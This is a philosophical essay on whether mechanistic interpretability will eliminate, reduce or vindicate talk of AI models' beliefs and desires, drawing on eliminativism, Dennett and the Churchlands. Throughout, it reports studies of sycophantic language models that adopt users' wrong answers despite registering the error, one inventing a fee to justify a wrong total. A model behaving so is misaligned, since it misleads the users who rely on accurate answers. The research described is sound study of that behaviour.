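# Will mechanistic explanation replace mental vocabulary for AI? Eliminativism and the real-patterns reply

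## The claim, and what it would mean to replace a mental term

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude toward a proposition. For example, Anna believes that it is raining and wants it to stop. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*: an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal.

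People now use this vocabulary for language models, the programs behind chatbots. They say that a model knows the capital of Peru, wants to be helpful, or is hiding something. Meanwhile, a field called mechanistic interpretability has grown up to study the same programs. Its aim, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), is to explain how neural networks work by finding the causal mechanisms underneath. If the field succeeds, researchers will be able to account for a model's output without mentioning beliefs or wants. Philosophers disagree about what should then happen to the mental words.

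Eliminativists expect mental vocabulary to be abandoned, a claim they first made about human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, they hold that some or all common-sense mental states do not exist and have no place in a mature science of the mind. The dispute concerned sensations in the 1960s and, as Lycan recounts, moved to the propositional attitudes in the 1980s, after *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Paul Churchland, 1981) argued that folk psychology is a theory and a false one. An eliminativist about AI expects researchers to stop using "believes" and "wants" in serious talk about models once they can explain the models' behaviour from internal variables. In a blog post on interpretability, Goedecke lists a version of this as one possible view, on which our concepts are not really in the models and later work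 will uncover how models actually think.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the opposite view of how mechanistic explanation affects mental vocabulary. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system. From the physical stance, one predicts it from its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one predicts that it will do what its makers (or natural selection) built it to do. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. For Dennett, belief and desire name patterns that the intentional stance picks out in behaviour, and such a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than an item-by-item list. Learning how the machinery works does not remove the pattern, and using it to predict behaviour still takes little effort. Beliefs are real on this account,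 but laboratory work could neither locate nor eliminate them.

### One wrong product, explained twice

Suppose a user tells an assistant that 7 × 8 = 54 and asks it to confirm. The assistant agrees. When someone else asks for the product without offering an opinion, the same assistant answers 56. A bystander says it "knows better but wants to please".

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and real cases look much the same. The nearest published prompts are in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), where users say they believe that 18 − 12 = 5 and then ask the model what it believes. In a case from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 correctly solved a problem about apples at two dollars each, then gave the user's wrong total of 19 as its final answer, citing an invented shopping-bag fee.

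The bystander's explanation relies on the familiar generalisation that someone who wants X, and believes that doing Y is the best way to get it, will tend to do Y unless something interferes. On this explanation, the assistant believes that the product is 56 but says 54 because it wants the user's approval more than it wants to be accurate, and believes that agreeing will win that approval. Without referring to the inside of the machine, the explanation predicts that the assistant will also give way on other arithmetic problems, and will go back to 56 when the user has no stake in the answer.

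Even "knows better" has some content that one can check from outside. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* also compares an older model, GPT-3.5, on easy and hard problems. The model adopted the user's wrong hint in 24 to 32 per cent of cases on the easier set and in none on the hard set. In the hard example given, it got the sum wrong, giving a number that matched neither the truth nor the hint. The paper calls this incapacity. A model that cannot do the sum has no better answer to override, so "knows better but wants to please" would describe it badly.

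The mechanistic explanation needs some machinery. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other components transform it; each adds its result to a running total for that token, which researchers call the residual stream. The numbers that arise while a particular text passes through are the activations. The weights, which training fixed beforehand, stay the same from one text to the next. At the end the model converts the last token's residual stream into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

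p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit of "56" is 4 higher than that of "54", then "56" is about 55 times as probable.

Researchers look for meaningful quantities inside this process. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to an identifiable property of the input or output, such as the user having just stated an opinion. Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, on the activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use that information, so researchers also intervene. They ablate a component (delete its contribution) or patch it (copy in its activation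 from a different run) and see whether the answer changes.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used all of these tools on three models with seven to nine billion weights each. They took four-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a line in which the user names a wrong option ("I believe the answer is (B)"). They kept the questions on which the model then switched to the user's option. Next they copied the last token's residual stream, one layer at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

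recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

Each Δ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the changed answer, measured in the patched run, the run with the user's opinion (the target) or the plain run. In a made-up example for the multiplication case, "56" leads by 4 in the plain run and trails by 2 in the target run. If patching a layer brings it to a lead of 1, the recovery is 3/6, so that layer accounts for half of the shift.

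In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recovery began to rise around layer 12 of 32. In a control run with no opinion, where the researchers only swapped the letters attached to two answers, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17. Chen and colleagues conclude that the user's opinion enters the last token's residual stream several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases the retrieval. They traced the opinion to a small set of early attention heads. Probes on those heads could decode the user's wrong answer, but could decode the correct one only weakly, if at all. Ablating the heads removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy on the plain questions only slightly.

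In an earlier experiment, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) patched activations from a run without the user's opinion into one that included it, which cut a Llama model's sycophancy by 36 per cent. The reverse swap raised sycophancy to 47 per cent.

In the multiplication case, the mechanistic account is roughly that the user's "54" leaves a trace in the final token's residual stream. Later heads that would otherwise have brought up 56 then bring up 54, which gets the highest logit, and the assistant prints it. This account doesn't use the terms "want" or "know". It is partly borrowed from work on factual recall, and may not apply to multiplication. Chen and colleagues left mathematics out of their questions because they thought multi-step computation probably relies on different mechanisms from recalling a fact, so a wrong product may not arise in the same way as a wrong answer about a noble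 gas.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, comes closer to the bystander's phrase. Using trivia facts and twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, Pandey asked whether a sycophantic model fails to detect the user's error or detects it and agrees anyway. In every model, many of the attention heads that mattered most for judging a false statement on its own also mattered most when a user pressed a false belief on the model. Zeroing the shared heads in Google's small Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent but barely changed accuracy at judging facts (69 to 70 per cent). Pandey takes this to show that the models register the error and agree anyway, but uses "lying" to mean only a signal in the residual stream that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent or about knowing as an experience.

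One could read these findings as showing what "knows better but wants to please" refers to, or as an early version of an explanation that will make the phrase unnecessary. We cannot tell from the experiments which reading is right, partly because "replacing" a term can mean several things.

### Six fates for an old term

Demons are the standard case of elimination. People once blamed fits and strange behaviour on evil spirits, and medicine now attributes them to conditions such as schizophrenia and Tourette's syndrome. Nothing in the modern account is an evil spirit under another name. The old statements about demons were all false, and the word "demon" referred to nothing.

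Physicists changed almost everything that people had thought about light, but they identified it with a form of electromagnetic radiation rather than concluding that it didn't exist. Philosophers call this reduction. In a reduction, the old statements are mostly true, and scientists discover what made them true.

In kind dissolution, scientists split up a category or regroup its members without denying that any of them exist. "Weed," for example, refers to real plants, but the category isn't useful to botanists because it depends on what gardeners dislike and doesn't match the natural groups of plants. Neuroscientists have had to consider kind dissolution for several folk categories of the human mind.

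A word can also be replaced while its category stays. Doctors now write "tuberculosis" on a chart where they once wrote "consumption", but both names refer to the same disease.

A term can also fall into disuse among professionals because they have a more precise one, even though the old term is still correct. A doctor who can name the exact virus that a patient has caught, for example, has little reason to call it a germ.

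Finally, the science may vindicate the old term. Researchers might find internal states with roughly the causal roles that folk psychology assigns to beliefs, even if the boundaries differ in places and no single mechanism corresponds to the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such states could justify taking belief talk as true even if the scientific list of basic states did not include beliefs. Vindication is weaker than reduction because it doesn't require a type of belief to be identical to a type of mechanism.

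These are ranges on a scale more than separate categories. Patricia and Paul Churchland themselves have often preferred the name "revisionary materialism", which leaves future science to settle how much of the old framework survives.

### How philosophers came to tell them apart

Philosophers took about fifteen years to draw the main distinction, between elimination and reduction, and still dispute its importance, although the distinctions look obvious when listed with examples.

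In *Word and Object* (1960), the American logician W. V. O. Quine suggested that terms for bodily states would serve better than mental terms: "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" He then asked whether a physicalist who talks this way has repudiated pain or merely given a theory of it, and answered that the difference is unreal. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, traces this answer to Quine's work on definition in mathematics. If a physiological expression can do everything that "angry" does in a complete theory, "angry" becomes redundant. One may describe that result as explaining anger or as getting rid of it.

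Richard Rorty (1965), in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, built a fuller view on the same doubt, defending what he called the disappearance form of the theory that sensations are brain processes. He imagined a tribe whose witch-doctors eat sacred mushrooms and then see demons beside the sick, such as a fat red one for pneumonia and a blue one with a long nose for epilepsy. We tell them that germs and viruses cause disease and that the mushrooms cause hallucinations. A clever witch-doctor replies that we have shown only that demons and germs always turn up together. Rorty thought our only remaining answer is that the account without demons is simpler, and that this answer is good enough. Sensations, he proposed, may be to a future physiology what demons are to modern medicine. Scientists might then ask us to stop saying "I'm in pain" and report instead that certain nerve fibres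 are firing.

Rorty then had to explain why we deny that demons exist but not that tables do, given that physics could in principle describe a table as a cloud of molecules without using the word "table". His answer was that we can drop "demon" without inconvenience, whereas dropping "table" would be monstrously inconvenient. For a term to be dropped, he said, the new laws must explain things so much better that changing how we speak is less trouble than translating old reports into new ones whenever we want an explanation. He thought that sensation talk would fail this condition, and that anyone who predicted the disappearance of the word "pain" was almost certainly wrong. He claimed only that we could drop it. He also limited the claim to sensations and postponed the case of thoughts, because talk about what a thought means raised separate problems. Anyone who applies his argument to "the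 model believes" has to address those problems.

Rorty's readers could not agree on what he had said. He wanted to challenge the existence of sensations, yet he also held that people who report pains need not believe anything false. Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, distinguish the positions. A reductive materialist says that sensations exist and are brain processes. A strong eliminativist says that there are no sensations and that "sensation", like "unicorn", denotes nothing. Rorty wanted a position between these two, on which the word denotes brain processes but there are no sensations.

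Lycan and Pappas argued that there is no tenable position between strong eliminativism and reduction. If the meaning of "sensation" rules out that a sensation is a brain process, and whatever we have been calling sensations is physical, then there are no sensations and our everyday reports of pain are false, which is strong eliminativism. If the meaning does not rule this out, then on Rorty's own view the English word "sensation" denotes brain processes. Brain processes exist, so "There are sensations" is true, which is reduction. They added that Rorty's appeal to convenience fails because he admitted that giving up sensation talk would be extremely inconvenient, which makes sensations like tables rather than demons.

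In 1974 Steven Savitt introduced two terms that are still used to classify changes of theory. A change is ontologically conservative if the things the old theory described have a place in the new one, as happened with light, and ontologically radical if they do not, as happened with demons.

A related confusion returned later under the name "scientific eliminativism". Several philosophers had argued that psychologists should give up broad folk categories because each lumps together different things. The usual examples are Paul Griffiths on emotion and Edouard Machery on concepts. Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn’t*, objects that these proposals would dissolve a category and shouldn't be called eliminativism. The claim that weeds are a poor botanical kind is different from the claim that there are no weeds, not a weaker version of it. Dropping a word isn't enough for elimination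 either, since medicine gave up the word "consumption" but still recognizes the disease, now called tuberculosis.

Tümkaya disputes this reading of the history. He argues that Quine and Rorty recognized the distinction between eliminating and reducing but denied that it mattered much. Their method was to revise, replace or retire psychological terms under pressure from a better science, and to decide what exists based on how that went. Ramsey also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, so most readers learn the tidy division between demons and light from one party to the dispute.

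Tümkaya may well be right about the founders, but the distinctions matter for language models. If "the model knows that the user is wrong" is false in the way that talk of demons is false, a safety case that rests on it has no support. A statement that is merely coarse could still support one, with some care.

### Lewis's test for an empty term

How would anyone find out that a mental term is empty? David Lewis, another American philosopher, gave a procedure in 1972. Collect the platitudes of common-sense psychology: people tend to believe what they plainly see, they act so as to get what they want given what they believe, and so on. Join them into one long statement T(belief, desire, ...), then take out the mental words and put variables in their place:

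∃x ∃y ... T(x, y, ...)

The result is the claim that some states, whatever they are, stand in these relations to one another, to what happens to the person and to what the person does. Logicians call it a Ramsey sentence, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Belief is then whatever fills the belief role, even if imperfectly. If nothing comes close to filling it, the term refers to nothing, and we may say there is no such state.

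The test can be applied to machines because it does not require the states to be made of anything in particular. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies it to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on plans and observations written in ordinary English. Their designers intend these written records to function as the platitudes say beliefs and desires do, so the paper concludes that, on Lewis's account, such agents would seem to qualify more or less directly. A bare language model is a harder case because it has no such records.

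In the multiplication example, a state that fills the role of "believes that 7 × 8 = 56" should lead the model to answer 56 when asked, to calculate an area of 56 square metres for a room seven metres by eight, and to mark 54 as an error in a pupil's homework. A state that did all this except when a user pressed the model to change its answer would come close to filling the role, but a state whose only effect was to produce the string "56" after the string "7 × 8 =" would not.

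The weak point is the word "close". Stephen Stich, who had argued for eliminativism in the 1980s, later objected that philosophers have no agreed measure of how much mismatch a term can survive, and that their intuitions about imaginary cases conflict. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a change of theory was conservative or radical. The encyclopedia's reply is that some terms, such as "black bile", have plainly failed to refer, whatever the right theory of reference turns out to be. This handles the clear cases but helps less with language models, where researchers may well find states that fill half of the role.

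### "The model believes that p"

Suppose we say that a model believes that 7 × 8 = 56. Elimination would require researchers to look for anything that plays the role of this belief and find nothing close. They might find one mechanism for completing the multiplication table, an unrelated one for marking homework and another for calculating areas, with no common state behind them and no stable pattern in the answers. "The model believes that 7 × 8 = 56" and "the model knows better" would then both be false. The search has to fail at every level of description, including behaviour, because a modern eliminativist claims that there are no beliefs at any level.

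Reducing a mental term would mean identifying the state it names with a mechanistic one. Chalmers suggests that attitudes active at the moment would be in a model's activations, and that standing attitudes, like the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person still has while asleep, would be in its weights. Researchers would say that believing p is having a particular arrangement of activations or weights, and the sentence "the model believes p" would stay true. Pandey's definition of lying as a signal in the residual stream has the form of such an identity, but it is a stipulation. To count as a reduction, the signal would also have to play the role that lying plays in folk psychology, which includes an intention to deceive.

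Chen and colleagues already provide a little evidence for kind dissolution, at least in the case of "wants to please". When the user named a preferred answer, the same early heads carried the opinion however the user phrased it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. A theorist might decide that "wants to please" covers two mechanisms and stop using it in theory, while granting that the model gave way both times. "Believes that p" could split in the same way, into what the weights store, what the model retrieves on a given run, and what it registers as false while agreeing.

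Renaming a mental term is easy to mistake for replacing it. Chalmers notes that people often prefer less loaded words for AI systems, such as "models", "goals" and "probabilities" instead of "beliefs", "desires" and "degrees of belief". These words have an advantage, since one can say a thermostat has a goal without implying that it has a mind. But if engineers write "the system's world model includes p" wherever they used to write "the system believes that p", and draw the same predictions from it, they have not eliminated the concept of belief.

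Finding one underlying state that accounts for many different outputs would vindicate a mental term. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) looks for such a state through behaviour, testing whether a model's answers and choices are compatible with a single latent belief state that would let an observer predict them. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looks inside the model. It hypothesises that a sycophantic model must suppress its "knowledge" of the right answer (the quotation marks are the paper's) and that the suppression leaves traces in the activations. If so, the traces should be stronger where the model is more confident of the correct answer, as the bystander's phrase would also suggest. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs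 Behavior*, warn against resting such a case on internals alone, because they consider current methods of matching features and circuits to folk categories too fragile.

If mental terms fell into disuse, "the model believes that p" would remain true, but specialists would stop saying it. An engineer who can see the model's activations might predict the 54 more accurately from the opinion heads than from a desire to please, which would meet Rorty's condition for that engineer. A user with only the chat window cannot inspect the heads, so that user has no alternative to mental terms.

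## The Churchlands' argument that folk psychology is a false theory

Paul Churchland expected "belief" and "desire" to go the way of "demon", and not merely to fall into disuse while remaining true. In his 1981 paper Churchland argued that completed neuroscience would displace folk psychology, along with the states it describes, and that people might one day report even their own thoughts in neuroscientific terms. He was writing about humans and other animals, and mentioned computers only in passing. One can set out his case in six steps:

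1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, so it could be false.
2. It leaves a great deal of mental life unexplained, including sleep, learning, memory and mental illness.
3. It has stagnated for at least twenty-five centuries.
4. Other common-sense theories, such as those about motion and the heavens, have proved false.
5. It fits poorly with the sciences that are growing up around it, and shows no sign of reducing to them.
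6. So a mature neuroscience will probably displace it, and we will conclude that there are no beliefs or desires.

The numbered argument is tidier than the one in the paper. Churchland used the false theories of motion and the heavens mainly to show that common sense contains theories at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them as a separate argument: folk theories usually turn out wrong, and the mind is harder to understand than falling bodies, so we would be very lucky if our folk theory of the mind were right. Churchland's conclusion was also more cautious than the last step. He wrote that a theory with this record is "a serious candidate for outright elimination", and he did not think the facts yet supported anything stronger.

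### Is folk psychology a theory?

Nobody learns folk psychology from a textbook, so calling it a theory needs some defence. Churchland began with the fact that ordinary people explain and predict one another's behaviour remarkably well. Explanations presuppose laws, he argued, even if the laws are rough and nobody states them. He wrote some of them out beside a law of physics:

- If x has mass m and a net force f acts on x, then x accelerates at f/m.
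- If x believes that p, and x believes that if p then q, then x believes that q, barring confusion, distraction and so on.

Churchland thought the two laws have the same structure, except that the physical law uses arithmetical relations between numbers and the psychological law uses logical relations between propositions. If we substitute "7 × 8 = 56" for p and "the user is wrong" for q, the psychological law lets us infer from an assistant's belief in the right product that it also believes the user has made a mistake. Anyone who says the assistant "knows better" is relying on a law of this kind.

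On this view, we adopt the hypothesis that someone has beliefs because it explains her behaviour better than its rivals do, not because we observe her beliefs or infer them by analogy with our own. A Martian with a very different psychology could be just as justified in adopting the same hypothesis about us. But like any hypothesis, it could be wrong, however useful it has been.

Several groups of philosophers deny that folk psychology is a theory. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle hold that everyday talk of beliefs is not meant to name inner causes of behaviour. Simulation theorists, such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, think we predict people by putting ourselves in their place and running our own decision-making on pretend beliefs and desires, which requires no theory. Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, distinguishes folk craft from folk science, but agrees that any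 part of folk psychology could in principle be overthrown. *The myth of folk psychology* (2012) grants what eliminativists say about the scientific psychology of the future, but objects that all their arguments depend on treating common sense as a competitor to that science.

The encyclopedia replies that an eliminativist needs only two claims: that our concept of belief sets some requirements, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. Cherubs are not part of any quasi-scientific theory, yet that gives us no reason to think they exist. This reply keeps eliminativism possible, but people didn't stop believing in cherubs because cherub lore had failed to make progress. Churchland's complaints that folk psychology fails to explain sleep and hasn't advanced since the ancient Greeks still require it to be a theory, because such failures count against something only if it was meant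 to explain and advance.

The Churchlands also need "folk psychology" to refer to one particular theory. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that the phrase is ambiguous. It may refer to a theory that people carry in their heads and use to predict what others will do, without being able to state it, or to the theory implicit in what people say about the mind. They argue that the case for eliminativism fails on some readings. For instance, if simulation theorists are right, there may be no theory in the head to be false.

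### Gaps and stagnation

Churchland also listed creative imagination, differences in intelligence, perceptual illusions and the ability to catch a fly ball on the run among the things that folk psychology fails to explain. He gave special weight to learning, which folk psychology treats as storing and rearranging beliefs. But infants and animals learn without language, and handling beliefs is itself a skill that a creature has to acquire, so a theory that starts from beliefs cannot explain how the creature acquired it.

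Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, replied that we have no good reason to expect a theory of ordinary human actions to explain sleep or muscular coordination as well. Scientists have often misjudged what a theory ought to cover. Early writers on optics thought a theory of light should explain facts that we now assign to the physiology and psychology of vision, and this expectation held the subject back. Critics of Lavoisier's chemistry complained that it explained how compounds form but not why metals are shiny and ductile.

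Churchland had already conceded part of this when he wrote that the failures do not yet show folk psychology to be false, only superficial. His point about learning is harder to dismiss than the one about sleep, because people constantly explain actions by what someone has learned, which puts learning within folk psychology's scope. But even here he showed at most that beliefs cannot fully explain learning, and a theory can be right about adults who have beliefs without explaining how infants acquire them.

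Churchland called folk psychology a stagnant or degenerating research programme, a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He based the charge of stagnation on a comparison with the ancient Greeks, claiming that our folk psychology is essentially theirs and that we are hardly better than Sophocles at explaining people with it. People also apply it to fewer things than they once did. They used to believe literally that the wind could be angry, the moon jealous and the river generous, and they made sacrifices accordingly. They have restricted such explanations to humans and the higher animals only in the last two or three thousand years.

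Horgan and Woodward doubted that folk psychology has stagnated. They suggested that Europeans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were more likely to explain conduct by lasting character traits, whereas people now often point to the situation (they invite the reader to compare Jane Austen with John Barth). They also suggested that people are now readier to suspect unconscious motives. They added that progress is the wrong standard, because someone who uses folk psychology resembles a detective or a historian, who applies general knowledge to a particular case and isn't trying to discover new laws.

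Folk psychology has also stimulated fruitful research programmes in scientific psychology, a reply the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to J. D. Greenwood (1991) as well as to Horgan and Woodward. Horgan and Woodward cited theories of memory, perception and learning that use states much like beliefs, along with work on how people explain one another's behaviour and deal with conflicts among their own attitudes. Some of these theories led to surprising predictions that experiments confirmed. Rejecting them because everyday folk psychology has not advanced would be like rejecting a physical theory of forces because ordinary ideas of pushing and pulling have not advanced. An eliminativist could answer that the psychologist's "belief" shares little with the ordinary one except the name, but that would have to be shown case by case, and Churchland's paper does not attempt it.

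### How bad is the record of folk theories?

Common sense once held that a moving object soon comes to rest unless something keeps pushing it, and that the sphere of the heavens turns daily. Both beliefs were false. If most folk theories have failed like this, folk psychology probably will too.

This induction rests on a poor sample. Churchland himself observed that people admit there is a theory within common sense only when the theory is ancient and obviously false. If so, the induction counts the failures but misses the successes, which nobody thinks of as theories. Horgan and Woodward give some examples of these successes. People have judged for thousands of years that a rock broke the pot and that lack of water killed the camel. These judgments rest on rough causal knowledge that has scarcely changed, and they are mostly true.

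Defenders of folk psychology such as Jerry Fodor and Patricia Kitcher also point to its success. We routinely predict what other people will do, and they argue that the best explanation is that the theory is roughly true. The Churchlands reply that a popular theory can look successful while misdescribing everything, since people overlook its failures until they have an alternative. Chemists once found it useful to think that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston. The comparison shows that success doesn't prove a theory true, but success may still be evidence for it, and folk psychology's successes are much more varied than those of phlogiston theory.

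### Nothing sentence-like in the brain

Churchland thought folk psychology did worst on its fit with other sciences. He argued that physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly form a single account of what humans are, and that beliefs and desires have no place in it. He compared folk psychology's position to that of alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

Patricia Churchland, Paul's wife and collaborator, made the misfit more specific in *Neurophilosophy* (1986). Beliefs, like sentences, appear to have parts in an order. Believing that Anna trusts Ben differs from believing that Ben trusts Anna, although the people and the relation are the same. But in the brain, cells fire at various rates and activity spreads among them. According to the encyclopedia's summary of her point, it is hard to see where anything resembling a sentence would be. In *Neural Representation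 and Neural Computation* (1990), Churchland and Sejnowski repeated the contrast with examples from artificial neural networks, including one that pronounced English text.

In *Neurophilosophy*, Patricia Churchland calls for a "co-evolution" of theories, in which research on the brain and research on thought and behaviour correct each other, rather than neuroscientists simply overruling psychologists. This leaves room for outcomes well short of elimination.

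Dennett answered that the argument, if it works, refutes Fodor rather than folk psychology. Fodor claimed that people think in an inner language, but someone who says that Anna believes it is raining hasn't claimed that there is a sentence in her head. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, objected that neurons are the wrong place to look for such sentences, just as a computer's wiring is the wrong place to look for a program's symbols.

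Horgan and Woodward attacked the step from "folk psychology does not reduce to neuroscience" to "folk psychology is false". They agreed that a reduction was unlikely, since nobody designed folk psychology to match twentieth-century science term by term. But the philosopher Donald Davidson had described how beliefs could be brain events without such a reduction. Anna's belief in a proposition might be one event in her brain, and Ben's belief in the same proposition a quite different event in his, with no law linking beliefs of that type to one type of brain event. Both beliefs would still exist and could cause what folk psychology takes them to cause. Horgan and Woodward found it very odd that Churchland never mentioned this view, and called his argument fallacious.

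Churchland's paper answers a related defence of folk psychology, functionalism, which identifies a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of. He imagined an alchemist defending alchemy in the same way. Alchemists attributed the shine and melting of metals to a spirit called mercury. When chemists object that there is no such spirit, the alchemist replies that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, a disposition to reflect light, to liquefy under heat and so on. Nothing in chemistry could then refute him. Churchland called this strategy a smokescreen and thought philosophers were using it to protect folk psychology.

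The alchemy story shows that a theory is not safe merely because it is abstract, but it does not repair the inference that Horgan and Woodward criticised. Alchemy failed because chemists could explain far more about metals than alchemists could, not simply because spirits were missing from the chemists' list. So the poor fit counts against beliefs only if neuroscientists can also explain ordinary actions better than folk psychology does. Paul Churchland hoped completed neuroscience would do this. Forty years after her book, Patricia Churchland (2026), in *Introduction to Issue of Principia on Neurophilosophy*, still describes the field as "data rich and theory poor".

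### The evidence of introspection

Many people will object that they can tell that they have beliefs. The Churchlands reply that introspection depends on theory, as perception does. When someone reports a belief, she applies a concept learned from her culture to some inner state, and her report is only as reliable as that concept. People once felt certain that they saw a sphere of stars turning in the night sky, and others have claimed to see demons. The encyclopedia also cites work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) that casts doubt on the reliability of introspection. Their experiments mostly concerned people's explanations of their own actions, and people can be wrong about why they acted while still having beliefs.

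Lycan offers another defense of common sense, adapted from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore was more certain that he had hands than he was of any philosophical premise used to deny that material objects exist. Lycan makes the same comparison for "Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa". He accepts that science can overturn common sense, as it did with the flat earth, but he argues that no scientific finding alone implies that there are no beliefs. The eliminativist also needs a philosophical premise that connects the finding to the conclusion, such as the principle that a person has beliefs only if her brain contains something like sentences. Lycan thinks any such premise will always be less plausible than the claim about Granny.

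### Can anyone believe that there are no beliefs?

The best-known objection is that eliminativism refutes itself. In 1925 the British philosopher C. D. Broad argued that a materialist who dismisses mental states as a mistake presupposes that people make mistaken judgments, which are themselves mental states. In the usual modern version, asserting something requires believing it, so an eliminativist who asserts that there are no beliefs must believe that there are none. At least one belief therefore exists, and she is wrong.

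The sentence "there are no beliefs" does not contradict itself, and it could be true in a world where nobody ever asserted it. Any contradiction would be between the sentence and the act of asserting it, and to find one there, a critic has to assume that assertion requires belief. Paul Churchland pointed out that this assumption belongs to a theory of meaning that takes folk psychology for granted. If eliminativism and that theory together lead to absurdity, one could just as well reject the theory of meaning.

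He illustrated this with a parody that he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, someone denies that vital spirit exists. A critic replies that if this were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit and would therefore be dead, and a dead person's noises mean nothing. The critic has assumed that only vital spirit can make a thing alive, which is what the speaker denies.

An argument begs the question if one of its premises would persuade only people who already accept its conclusion. The simple version of the charge does this, because someone who doubts that there are beliefs has no reason to grant that assertion requires them. Lycan calls this objection "hopeless", even though he thinks eliminativism is indefensible. The parody is imperfect because biologists can now explain what makes something alive without mentioning vital spirit, while eliminativists have yet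 to give a comparable account of assertion without belief. They still need one, but lacking it doesn't mean they contradict themselves.

Paul Boghossian developed a more careful version of this objection in 1990. He argued that the reasons for denying that thoughts have content apply equally to sentences. But an eliminativist who calls folk psychology false needs sentences with content, since only a sentence that means something can be false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that Boghossian, too, assumes a theory many eliminativists would reject, that a sentence's meaning is based on the conditions under which it is true. They thought his argument showed that eliminativism is implausible but not that it is incoherent.

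Churchland needs the notion of truth to argue that folk psychology is a false theory, but he also speculated that people might one day do without it. He imagined a future people who replace ordinary language with a more powerful system of "übersatzen", strings that nobody evaluates as true or false. Propositional attitudes would disappear along with sentences. These people could not state his thesis, since they would have no way to call folk psychology false.

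### The same argument about language models

Churchland's 1981 paper predates language models by decades, but one can construct a counterpart to his argument by putting models where he put people:

1. Anyone who says what a model believes or wants applies an empirical theory to it, and the theory could be false of models.
2. The theory leaves much of what models do unexplained.
3. It is not getting any better at explaining them.
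4. Folk psychology has nearly always proved false when people applied it to things other than humans and animals.
5. Accounts of models in terms of weights and activations contain nothing that answers to beliefs or wants.
6. So mechanistic accounts will displace belief talk about models, and we will conclude that models never had beliefs.

The claim that such talk could be false is easier to defend for models than for people, because people developed the vocabulary to deal with one another, and a language model is a very different kind of system. Simulation theory is also a weaker defense of the vocabulary for models. If I predict another person by running my own decision-making on her supposed beliefs, I assume that she decides much as I do. That assumption is reasonable for another human but much less obviously so for a language model.

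A defender might answer that an assistant is an artefact whose makers intended it to act like something with beliefs and aims. Churchland anticipated this defence, pointing out that when a mousetrap fails to do what its description requires, we blame the mousetrap, so the failure never counts against the description. He thought that functionalists relied too much on examples from machines and so had stopped testing folk psychology. The defence only partly works for language models, because engineers specify the behaviour they want but do not build the internal mechanisms by hand. Training finds some arrangement of weights that produces the behaviour, and whether that arrangement includes anything like a belief remains an empirical question.

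Folk psychology leaves much of a model's behaviour unexplained. Saying "It wants to please" doesn't explain how a network gets from 7 and 8 to 56, or how training turned random weights into a network that can. Nor does it show that "Are you sure?" and "I think it's 54" act through different attention heads, as Chen and colleagues found. But Horgan and Woodward's reply applies equally to models and people. The bystander wanted to know why the assistant agreed with the user, and an explanation of that need not cover arithmetic or training.

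The charge of stagnation is the weakest part of the argument when applied to AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and a few years of use cannot show that a way of explaining models has stopped making progress. An eliminativist might reply that the theory is twenty-five centuries old even if this application of it is new. But then the history no longer fits Churchland's story of retreat. People stopped using folk psychology to explain the wind and the rivers, but they have now extended it to AI, which can be read either as a new success or as a relapse into animism.

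The failure of animism counts more against applying folk psychology to language models than to people. Folk psychology has worked well for humans and many animals but badly for weather, rivers and the moon, so a sceptic can fairly ask why a computer program should be grouped with humans. The best answer is that language models learn to continue text written by people who had learned to explain one another by beliefs and desires, and who wrote down what such people say and do. It would therefore be less surprising if folk psychology predicted the behaviour of a language model than if it predicted that of a river.

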